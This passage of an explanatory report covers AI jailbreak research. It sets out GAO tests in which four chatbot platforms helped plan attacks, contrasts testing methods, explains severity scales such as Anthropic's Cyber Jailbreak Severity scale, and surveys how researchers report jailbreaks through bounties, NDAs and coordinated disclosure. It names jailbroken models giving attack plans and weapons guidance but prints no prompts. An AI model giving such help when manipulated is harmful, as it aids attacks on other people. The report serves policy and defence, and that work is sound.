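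The checks also found mistakes in the plans. One plan put roads in the wrong places, and investigators found high walls that would have blocked the view of another plan's targets (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). GAO still concluded that all four platforms had provided enough information to plan and execute an attack. An attacker who scouted the location could have noticed such errors, as the investigators did.

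According to GAO, the main benefit to an attacker was that the platforms combined existing information into a workable plan within hours, rather than weeks or months. That would considerably help an attacker with little time. Four single tests cannot measure this benefit reliably, because that would require comparing many people using AI with similar people using only a search engine.

The results also cannot be used to rank the companies. GAO labelled the platforms A to D without revealing their names. Even with the names, a comparison would mean little, because GAO tested each platform only once and used different scenarios. GAO also noted that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

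In response to GAO's findings, Anthropic said it could not verify them, but accepted that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI said it was working to improve safety with each release. ABC News reports that all four companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

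### Why the results seem to conflict

The main tests differed in several ways at once.

| Test | How the testers worked | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | Experts developed attacks before launch, with inside information about the GPT-5.6 safeguards | A universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI, Sol and Astra cyber refusals | OpenAI used its own set of jailbreak tests | A refusal by the model |
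| Timm and colleagues, four companies' models | Software sent 1,500 prepared attacks to public models | A compliant answer to 75% of requests in one area |
| GAO, four platforms | Investigators spent up to 12 hours on each platform | One plan that GAO considered workable |

UK AISI's and FAR.AI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol could both be correct, because the two tests differed. UK AISI's experts could adapt their attacks after each failure, but FAR.AI's software could not. UK AISI tested the model before its launch and FAR.AI tested the public version, by which time OpenAI may have fixed the jailbreaks that UK AISI found.

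Sol's results also depend on which layers the testers examined. The model refused only 59% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, yet none of FAR.AI's attacks was a universal jailbreak against the complete service. The classifiers may explain the difference, by stopping much of what the model would have answered. But the two tests used different attacks, and FAR.AI did not measure how much each layer contributed.

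GAO's task was easier in one important way, because its investigators needed only one plan from each platform. FAR.AI would not count a technique as universal if it worked on only 40 of the 72 requests in one of its areas, because the threshold is 54. An attacker who needed answers to ten of those requests would still get five or six on average, and could rephrase the rest or switch to another technique.

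GAO's scenarios also involved conventional weapons, whereas developers have concentrated their strongest safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Davies's example of five hours for biology and ten minutes for other harms suggests that this difference could matter a great deal, although FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for explosives in the Claude and GPT models either.

The length of the conversation can change which model looks safest. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) found that models ranked differently under single-prompt attacks than under attacks that continued over several turns. The researchers work for Cisco, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but their result gives buyers a reason to ask how a developer obtained its score.

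Test results also go out of date quickly. Google has released Gemini 4 since FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic has replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.2, and OpenAI has moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's encouraging result for GPT-6.2 Astra with its full safeguards covered only requests about evading biosecurity screening.

A newer model may not be better protected. Of the expert attacks that Timm and colleagues tried on Grok 4.3, ten were universal jailbreaks for biology, and none of those ten worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5. But in the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

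## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A reported jailbreak may be a trivial lapse or a method that gets the model to help with almost any attack. Developers need to know how serious it is so they can decide how fast to respond, and governments so they can decide whether to step in. In July 2026, shortly after a dispute with the US government over how serious one reported jailbreak was, Anthropic noted that there was no agreed way to describe severity. It wanted developers and governments to be able to discuss the risks in consistent terms.

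Developers also need ratings to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, because they cannot fix them all. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

### How software flaws are rated

Security teams have long faced a similar problem with software flaws. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, assessors start with properties of the flaw that stay the same over time and for every user, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network. They can then adjust the score for things that change, such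 as whether attackers have a working exploit, and for a particular organisation's circumstances. If they leave these adjustments out, the score is calculated with worst-case values.

The danger of a jailbreak depends on how much the model's help adds to the other tools an attacker has. By contrast, a software flaw that lets strangers take over a server is serious whatever other tools they have.

Resilient Cyber argues that severity also depends on where a company uses the model. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous to its owner than a jailbroken agent that can change the company's main computer systems. Resilient Cyber is describing the risk to the company that deploys the model, while developers and governments worry mostly about attacks on other people.

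Experience with CVSS also suggests that severity scores should not be the only basis for setting priorities. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity was no better than choosing at random. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores and now uses a decision method that also considers factors such as whether attackers are exploiting the flaw.

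### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic modelled its proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale on CVSS. It published a draft in early July 2026 and was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, according to Quartz (2026). An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
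| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools offer the same help | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
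| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain depends on how much the answers would help someone who already knows cybersecurity, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker must be at prompting language models. So a jailbreak could give a security expert enormous help and still be very hard to use.

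Unreliable answers reduce the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists twenty supposed vulnerabilities and only one is real, then to identify it, the attacker needs the same expertise the model was supposed to provide.

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the level: Informational (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a well-known way of attacking databases, is CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials.

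If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and rates the finding CJS-0. Without this rule, a useless jailbreak could receive points for being public, easy to use and effective on many tasks.

Assessors can also raise the calculated level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it:

- A particular answer is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
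- The developer has no way to fix the problem soon.
- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with other unfixed ones.

This rule prevents a developer from calculating a high level and then explaining it away. It does less to prevent bias in the original scores, because an assessor who wanted a low rating could get one by scoring capability gain as zero, without overriding the total.

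Adding the scores can also hide differences between jailbreaks, so the four separate scores are more informative than the level alone. A secret technique that greatly helps experts might have the same total as a public prompt that gives modest help. The developer may have time to fix the first carefully, but attackers could already be using the second.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

To illustrate capability gain, Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model so that it finds Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

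The jailbreak would have greatly increased an attacker's capabilities in December 2021, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell then. If someone did the same with a model today, the capability gain would be zero because every scanner detects the flaw, and the finding would be rated CJS-0 even though the model had done the same thing. Log4Shell can still endanger a server whose owner never installed the patch, but the jailbreak no longer adds to that danger.

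Log4Shell, the 2021 case, also shows why assessors may need to raise a jailbreak's severity level. A jailbreak that only got a model to find Log4Shell would score zero for breadth, and if a trusted tester kept it secret, it would also score zero for discoverability. Those zeros would lower its total score even though the flaw threatened servers around the world. Anthropic says an answer could justify a higher level if, for example, it revealed a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software.

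### Other ways to judge severity

Ben Hayum of CNAS had proposed four somewhat different axes on June 26, 2026:

- **Universality:** whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields.
- **Depth:** whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent.
- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the model's help is, from information that people can already find elsewhere to help with severe harm that an attacker could not otherwise cause.
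- **Diffusion:** how widely the technique has spread or could spread, from one skilled team to anyone who reads a published prompt.

Unlocks resembles Anthropic's capability gain, and diffusion resembles discoverability. Depth has no direct equivalent on the CJS scale, but it can make a large difference in cybersecurity, where a serious attack may take hundreds of steps. Depth can also change quickly. UK AISI's testers developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days.

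Hayum does not combine the four axes into a single score. CAISI and the National Security Agency would assess each jailbreak and match the response to the risk, from an ordinary fix to identity checks or withdrawing public access. This leaves room for judgment, but two officials could agree on a jailbreak's rating on all four axes and still disagree on the response.

OpenAI rates a jailbreak by testing the jailbroken model. It first assesses coverage gain, which is how much more the model will do that OpenAI's policies forbid. If there is a gain, OpenAI measures capability degradation, which is how much worse the model performs when jailbroken. In cybersecurity, testers screen jailbreaks on a small part of ExploitBench and then run the full benchmark.

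ExploitBench covers 41 known vulnerabilities. For each one, a model earns credit for up to 16 steps, from reaching the flawed code to running code of its choice. Astra gets a perfect score when OpenAI relaxes its safeguards for vetted users, so a lower score under a jailbreak would mean the jailbreak had reduced the model's ability or the safeguards had still blocked some of the work.

OpenAI therefore compares the jailbroken model with the same model working freely, whereas Anthropic compares it with other tools. OpenAI's comparison is easier to measure, but it doesn't show whether an attacker gains anything new. OpenAI suspects that Astra's training data included information about some of the benchmark's vulnerabilities. In one test, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different published flaw from memory. A jailbroken model might do well on such a benchmark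 partly by repeating information that attackers can already find.

### One finding under three schemes

Suppose a researcher publishes a prompt that gets a frontier model to write exploits for hundreds of old, well-known flaws. The prompt works throughout long agent tasks and doesn't make the model less capable. But free tools already contain exploits for all of these flaws.

| Scheme | Assessment | Result |
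|---|---|---|
| CJS | Existing tools offer the same help, so the capability gain is zero | CJS-0 |
| Hayum's axes | Depth and diffusion are high, universality is moderate, and unlocks is low | Depends on how officials weigh the axes |
| OpenAI's measurements | The model does much that the policy forbids and loses no ability | Serious on both measurements |

OpenAI's measurements show that the safeguards have failed, which engineers need to know even if the failure is harmless. The CJS rating shows that attackers have gained nothing from the exploits in the report.

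But the same prompt might also work on newly discovered flaws, for which no free exploits exist, and the capability gain could then be very large. The person who reported the technique may have tested it only on easy tasks, so an assessor should try it on harder ones before accepting a score of zero.

### Developers grading themselves

Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, object in AI Frontiers that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by rules that outsiders cannot see. The same finding might be rated top severity at one company and unimportant at another. Developers like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing, which gives them a reason to understate what testers find. Gleave says developers dispute severity ratings even with FAR.AI, which tests models for many of them before release. Both men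 have reported jailbreaks themselves, so they know the problem firsthand but also have a stake in it.

They propose that each developer publish rules detailed enough for an expert to check a grade. A researcher who disagreed with the grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such cases in published statistics. Eventually, an independent organisation would grade jailbreaks for the whole industry. Researchers paid through bug bounties may have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate severity, so independent grading would protect developers as well.

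Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale, which makes Anthropic's rules public. Publishing the rules does not settle who applies them, and Anthropic had a stake in how the rules treat capability gain. In the June dispute, it had argued that less capable models could reproduce the reported results, an argument that leads to a low rating under the draft scale. The rule may still be right, but it would be more convincing if someone other than the developer applied it.

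Resilient Cyber proposes that an independent body own the scale, preferably OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance and is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that scoring project. Independent ownership would help keep the rules consistent, but it would not by itself make the grades independent. For example, FIRST maintains CVSS, but software companies often use it to score flaws in their own products.

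Hayum's proposal would have government agencies grade jailbreaks. Agencies have no product to sell, but they may have their own reasons to be cautious, because officials could be blamed for an attack they failed to prevent, while an unnecessary restriction would mostly harm users and the developer.

### Choosing what counts as an existing tool

Capability gain depends heavily on the baseline, meaning the tools the assessor assumes an attacker already has. In an invented example, an expert needs 40 hours to find a certain kind of flaw with ordinary scanners, 10 hours with the best open-weight model, and 8 hours with a jailbroken frontier model. The jailbreak saves 80% of the time compared with the scanners, but only 20% compared with the open-weight model. Two honest assessors who chose different baselines could therefore disagree about how much capability the same jailbreak adds.

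The baseline is a particular problem when several models share a weakness. If attackers can jailbreak two companies' models with equal ease and no other tool offers the same help, each company may count the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool. Both would then find zero capability gain, even though fixing both models would take that help away from attackers. Assessors could avoid this by excluding other jailbroken models from the baseline. Testing each reported jailbreak on models across the industry, as CNAS proposes, would help reveal such cases.

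Assessors could instead use a fixed baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools of 2021, so small improvements are counted together even if each adds little to the one before. But a jailbreak could keep a high rating long after free tools gave everyone the same help. Anthropic's moving baseline is more useful for deciding what to repair, because it shows whether a repair would deny attackers anything. Assessors could make their ratings easier to check by stating which tools they compared against and when.

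### Whether the scale suits biology

Anthropic designed the CJS scale for cybersecurity, and its scoring would need to change for biology. To get the highest score for capability gain, a jailbreak must produce expert-level answers or greatly benefit experts. In biology, OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices trying to create a known threat. A jailbreak that helps only novices could therefore score fairly low on the CJS scale even though it is what the biology safeguards should prevent.

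A moving baseline is also less reassuring in biology than in cybersecurity. Once scanners could detect Log4Shell, defenders could use them to find and repair vulnerable servers. If several models could already explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, jailbreaking another would add little, but the spread of that knowledge would not give people a similar way to protect themselves.

Severity is also harder to test for biological misuse than for cyberattacks. A tester can run an exploit on an isolated computer to see whether it works, but cannot safely make a pathogen to check a model's instructions. SecureBio's BioTIER test measures whether a model refuses the right requests. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures do not measure how dangerous the remaining answers were, and SecureBio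 noted when testing Sol that such answers can differ considerably in risk.

Biologists could keep Anthropic's four axes but rewrite the scoring. Breadth might deserve more weight, because OpenAI expects that someone making a biological weapon would need help with many separate steps. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to create severity frameworks for other catastrophic risks and suggest drawing on existing standards such as BioTIER. Hayum's axes already apply to any field, but the assessor must still make the difficult judgment about biological danger.

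### Progress towards a common scale

Anthropic called the July scale an early draft and asked for criticism. On September 1, OpenAI said it was working with industry partners to define a common jailbreak rating system.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. Since OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, this is probably the common system that OpenAI had mentioned. A shared scale would make it harder for two companies to give the same finding very different ratings, but the Forum represents the developers, so the objection that they are grading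 themselves remains.

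## How researchers report jailbreaks to developers

People who find a flaw in ordinary software usually follow coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately to the company, give it a fixed time to repair the flaw, and then publish it. The private period keeps the flaw from attackers while users are still exposed. The deadline gives the company a reason to act, because the flaw will become public whether or not the company has repaired it.

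Disclosure deadlines vary. When Anthropic finds flaws in other organisations' software, it aims to share details with defenders after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch is released.

Many companies invite reports through a vulnerability disclosure programme. They don't pay for these reports, but they usually promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the programme's rules, a promise known as safe harbour. In a bug bounty, the company also pays for valid reports.

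Some flaws affect many companies' products. The CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has handled such cases since 1988, according to AI Frontiers. It receives the report, works with the affected companies on repairs and a publication date, then issues a public advisory. No company can keep the flaw secret indefinitely, because the center and the other companies also know about it.

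### One jailbreak, five companies

Suppose an independent researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers about biological weapons from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher would tell all five companies privately and agree with them on a publication date, but in practice each company has different rules.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that defeats its classifiers. The maximum was $15,000 when the company announced an earlier version, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Researchers must apply, and those accepted get free access to a model with its current classifiers, along with a set of harmful biology questions that the jailbreak must get the model to answer in detail.

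Participants must also sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They can reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to discuss any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may share or publish their submissions for safety research and related purposes, with no time limit.

In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Researchers must apply and sign an NDA to take part. In the version for GPT-5.5, a single prompt had to get answers to five questions in a fresh conversation without triggering moderation. The NDA for that version covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*.

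Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in AI Frontiers that a researcher outside a bounty programme has nowhere safe to report such a jailbreak directly, which is too strong for Anthropic but fits OpenAI better. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats, and Anthropic accepts other jailbreaks by email. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as attackers hijacking a user's AI agent, but it excluded jailbreaks, which it handles through occasional private campaigns.

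The researcher would find it easier to report a cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. After the US government restricted that model, Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bug bounties. Anyone can submit a report, without signing an NDA. Reporters are not paid, but they can tell other affected developers and can publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

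Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than about biological ones because it faced more outside pressure over cyber, not because the risk is lower. More secrecy may also be justified in biology, where defenders gain less from publication.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their bug bounties. Google directs people to report them through the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they could label an answer as unsafe but could not explain the jailbreak method, and they received no acknowledgement. Meta does accept reports of privacy and security problems in its language models, such as ways to extract training data.

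SpaceXAI's contact file for security researchers, still under the company's former name, xAI, lists its safety team's email address for jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. SpaceXAI may have acted on the report, but without an answer, a researcher cannot tell when it is safe to publish.

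| Company and subject | Where a jailbreak report can go | Top reward | NDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Bounty for approved applicants | $35,000 | Required |
| Anthropic, biology | Public form | None advertised | None advertised |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open programme | None | No |
| OpenAI, biology | Bounty for approved applicants | $50,000 | Required |
| Google | Feedback buttons | None | No |
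| Meta | No dedicated route | None | Not applicable |
| SpaceXAI | Safety team's email address | None | No |

The researcher could also take the finding to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty for generative AI, which pays for jailbreaks of widely used models from any company. It generally rates jailbreaks from low to high severity and pays up to $5,000 for those ratings. After agreeing terms with the researcher, 0DIN tries to contact the affected company and offers it the full details. Researchers can therefore be paid for jailbreaks of Google's and Meta's models, but the companies do not have to accept the reports.

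### Legal risk and unanswered reports

Looking for jailbreaks can expose a researcher to legal risk. Asking a model for dangerous information usually violates the developer's usage policy, and safe harbour promises may not cover it. For example, Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow the rules of its ordinary bug bounty in good faith, but that bounty excludes jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether the promise protects someone who reports one by email.

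Even well-connected researchers have trouble reporting jailbreaks to developers. Gleave says that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee any action. He and Barton-Cooper have often needed personal contacts to get a report to the right team.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore reports partly because they fear lawsuits. If a company acknowledges a jailbreak and someone later uses it to cause harm, the acknowledgment could help victims prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who have warned of this incentive, but they have no direct evidence that it explains any particular company's silence. Ignoring reports could also be risky if victims later found the unanswered emails.

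### Disclosure policies across the industry

The same gaps exist beyond these five companies. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* examined 264 companies from product lists compiled by the research firm Gartner. The researchers found no public way to report flaws at 96 of them (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI-related risks in their policies.

Companies were more willing to accept AI problems that resemble ordinary security flaws. The acceptance rate was 90% for model extraction (copying a model through its answers), 71% for prompt injection (text from someone else that takes control of a model), 45% for harmful outputs and 27% for jailbreaks. Yet the researchers found that most of the real AI incidents in a public database involved harmful content.

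The researchers sorted the companies into three groups. They classed 46 as proactive because these companies specified which AI problems they would accept or reject. Another 115 did not discuss AI vulnerabilities. The remaining 103 either dismissed reports about AI or had no reporting channel.

The 36% figure makes leading developers look worse than they are, because most of the 264 companies do not build frontier models. Only 8% of the companies that provide models had no channel. Some companies with a channel, such as Google and Meta, still do not accept jailbreaks. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% offered safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others.

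### Google's case against jailbreak bounties

In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) gave three reasons why Google had left jailbreaks out of its bug bounty. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to judge. Google rewards the first person to report a bug, but it is difficult to decide whether two similar jailbreaks are the same. And a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so it may be impossible to fix them all.

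Brown and Jaycox also found reports about AI hard to reproduce. A jailbreak might work only once in a hundred attempts, so when their attempts failed, Google's staff could not tell whether the report was wrong or they had been unlucky.

OpenAI once took a similar view. It wrote in its earlier bug bounty rules that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and directed people to a separate form (OpenAI). It has since created the biology bounty, but its public programmes still exclude jailbreaks.

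Other programmes have partly solved Google's problems. OpenAI and Anthropic judge biology jailbreaks against fixed sets of questions, which gives them a consistent measure of success. For prompt injection, OpenAI requires an attack to work at least half the time. 0DIN splits the reward when researchers submit the same jailbreak within a week of each other and it is of at least medium severity. The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is weak for severe misuse, which mostly harms other people.

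Google later gave the further reason that fixing these problems takes long-term work by people from several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 partly supports their claim, although it also blocked more harmless work. Even before a fix exists, a developer can use a report to search past conversations for people who have used the technique.

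Brown and Jaycox planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to judge their impact and identify duplicates. But when Google launched a dedicated AI bounty with rewards of up to $20,000, it still excluded jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google again preferred reports made inside its products. Those reports should include details of the model and the context, which could make an answer easier to reproduce but don't replace an explanation of how the jailbreak works.

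### Principles from the UK agencies

In September 2025, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre published *From bugs to bypasses*, a piece of advice for developers who want to accept reports from the public. It adapts software security practices to jailbreaks. According to Professional Security, it draws partly on UK AISI's experience of testing safeguards and judging a public red-teaming competition.

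The agencies recommend that a developer define the programme's scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. Before opening the programme, the developer should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique number and letting researchers copy and share what they found (Infosecurity Magazine).

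The biology bounties meet the first recommendation well, because participants receive specific questions to answer. Google's feedback buttons do poorly on tracking, because the person who submits a report cannot follow its progress.

The agencies warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work and that a bounty does not automatically make a model safer. A developer with poor basic security might collect valuable reports without being able to handle them properly. The agencies left open how public these programmes should be and how companies should work together on attacks that affect several models.

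### Confidentiality and early publication

Publishing a jailbreak before the developer fixes it could let anyone who reads about it get dangerous help from the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep such findings secret for a time, but they argue that the current NDAs cover too much and last too long.

In traditional coordinated disclosure, the researcher waits a few months before publishing and can privately warn other affected companies in the meantime. Anthropic's biology NDA still applies after the flaw is fixed, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both companies' agreements as indefinite. They also find it unclear whether participants may tell a second developer about a jailbreak that also works on its model. The researcher in the example might therefore have to choose between collecting Anthropic's reward and warning the other four companies.

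The secrecy also makes it hard for governments and the public to learn how many serious jailbreaks researchers find and how quickly developers fix them. A developer can publish good results from its own testing while the people who broke its safeguards can't discuss what they found.

Strict NDAs may encourage early publication, because some researchers refuse to sign them and instead post their jailbreaks on social media. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, many users of the technology forum Hacker News complained that participants would have to keep quiet even if OpenAI rejected their reports. Anthropic has warned that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, people might sell jailbreaks on the black market. The evidence that NDAs drive researchers away is mostly anecdotal, and nobody has measured how many would report privately under better terms.

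Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements. Researchers would keep their full prompts and the model's harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. Google already has a permissive policy on the bugs it pays for, which Brown and Jaycox sum up as "we buy bugs, not silence". It asks researchers for reasonable notice before they publish.

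A fixed publication deadline is harder to justify for a jailbreak than for a software flaw. A developer might block the reported technique but miss a close variation, and the jailbreak might still work on another company's model. 0DIN sets a deadline only for flaws in applications, giving a company that responds up to 120 days before publication. For flaws in models, it waits to publish until it judges that they no longer significantly affect mainstream models.

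This reduces the danger of early publication but removes the pressure of a deadline. If a company never fixed a jailbreak, 0DIN might not publish it until the affected models had gone out of use. Publishing general descriptions, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, would let the public learn of the problem sooner. This is safer than publishing full prompts, although a skilled attacker might still work out the technique from a general description.

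### Reaching several developers at once

After a developer receives a report, it can warn others through the Frontier Model Forum. All its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in AI capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks as one example of what they may share.

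The sharing is voluntary and covers only part of the industry. In June, the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), listed its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI was not among them.

The agreement could partly make up for restrictive NDAs. Anthropic's terms allow it to share what bounty participants submit, so it could warn OpenAI, Google and Meta about a jailbreak even if the researcher could not. But the researcher cannot require Anthropic to warn them and might never learn whether it did.

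In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety methods, which had helped them strengthen their models. This claim is difficult to judge without knowing how many jailbreaks they shared or how quickly the recipients responded. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use the channel.

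Confidential sharing between companies serves a different purpose from reporting incidents to a government. In a May policy brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) warned that treating the two as the same could produce a system too broad to be useful or too narrow for meaningful oversight.

The CERT Coordination Center has tried to coordinate a response to jailbreaks that affected many companies. In April 2025, it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a notice about two techniques found by David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle. One worked on eight companies' services and the other on seven, with almost no change in wording. The center rated each as low severity but was concerned that so many systems shared the same weaknesses.

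It notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on March 6, Meta on March 18, and X, whose service was Grok, on April 8. It published on April 25, which gave the first five companies 50 days to respond, Meta 38 and X 17.

The center was able to warn the companies and publish the problem, but its notice does not make clear which companies fixed it. According to the notice, several changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. The only company statement it includes is from DeepSeek, which considered the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. The notice lists the status of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and X as unknown.

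A newer tool, FLARE-AI, is meant to make it easier to send one report to many organisations. Filling out separate forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They studied 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, then released the tool as a demonstration in July 2026.

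FLARE-AI requires reporters to fill in six fields and offers up to 30 for more detail. It then suggests which developers, coordinators and incident databases should receive the report, and the reporter chooses among them. It produces the report in a standard format that the recipients' software can read.

Researchers can also send a jailbreak report to VINCE, the CERT Coordination Center's system for handling reports. According to Carnegie Mellon University, specialists there review the report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also publish a notice and assign a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known flaw. For a researcher whose jailbreak works on five companies' models, this is probably the closest existing equivalent to coordinated disclosure in software.

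At launch, however, FLARE-AI could deliver reports directly only to the few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Zhu and colleagues were still working to connect others and gave no figures for how many people had used the tool. Anthropic and Google advised on its design, but this does not commit them to fixing the problems people report through it. Earlier in the project, Longpre acknowledged that companies would need to change their policies for it to succeed, as Myers reported for Stanford University.

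### The proposal for an independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want one independent organisation to manage the process from the first report to publication. Researchers could submit jailbreaks at any time of year, after an identity check and under the narrower confidentiality terms. The organisation would judge severity on a common scale, with help from outside specialists, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once.

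The developers would then have a limited time to fix the problem before publication. Meanwhile, the clearinghouse would help them share solutions, such as by securely storing examples they could use to train classifiers. Afterwards, it would help the researcher publish and would pay them a bounty funded by participating developers. It would also release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

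The researcher in the example would then have one report, one agreement and one timetable instead of five of each. The published figures would also put pressure on slow developers. At present, a serious jailbreak may go unfixed for months without anyone but the developer knowing.

The clearinghouse would still depend on developers' cooperation. It could not force them to repair a model, and the CERT Coordination Center's experience in 2025 suggests that some might not respond publicly. If developers funded it, they might gain influence over how it graded their models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that all the leading developers help write the severity scale, which could encourage them to take part but would also give them a chance to weaken the scale.

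A central collection of working jailbreaks would be a valuable target for attackers. Notifying many companies at once also means more people could leak a technique before every company has fixed its models. The clearinghouse could limit this risk by sending each company only the details it needs, but a company might need the full technique to test its own model.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers, without waiting for the clearinghouse, to narrow their NDAs and to run year-round jailbreak bounties that cover both cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

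## How government institutes test safeguards and share findings

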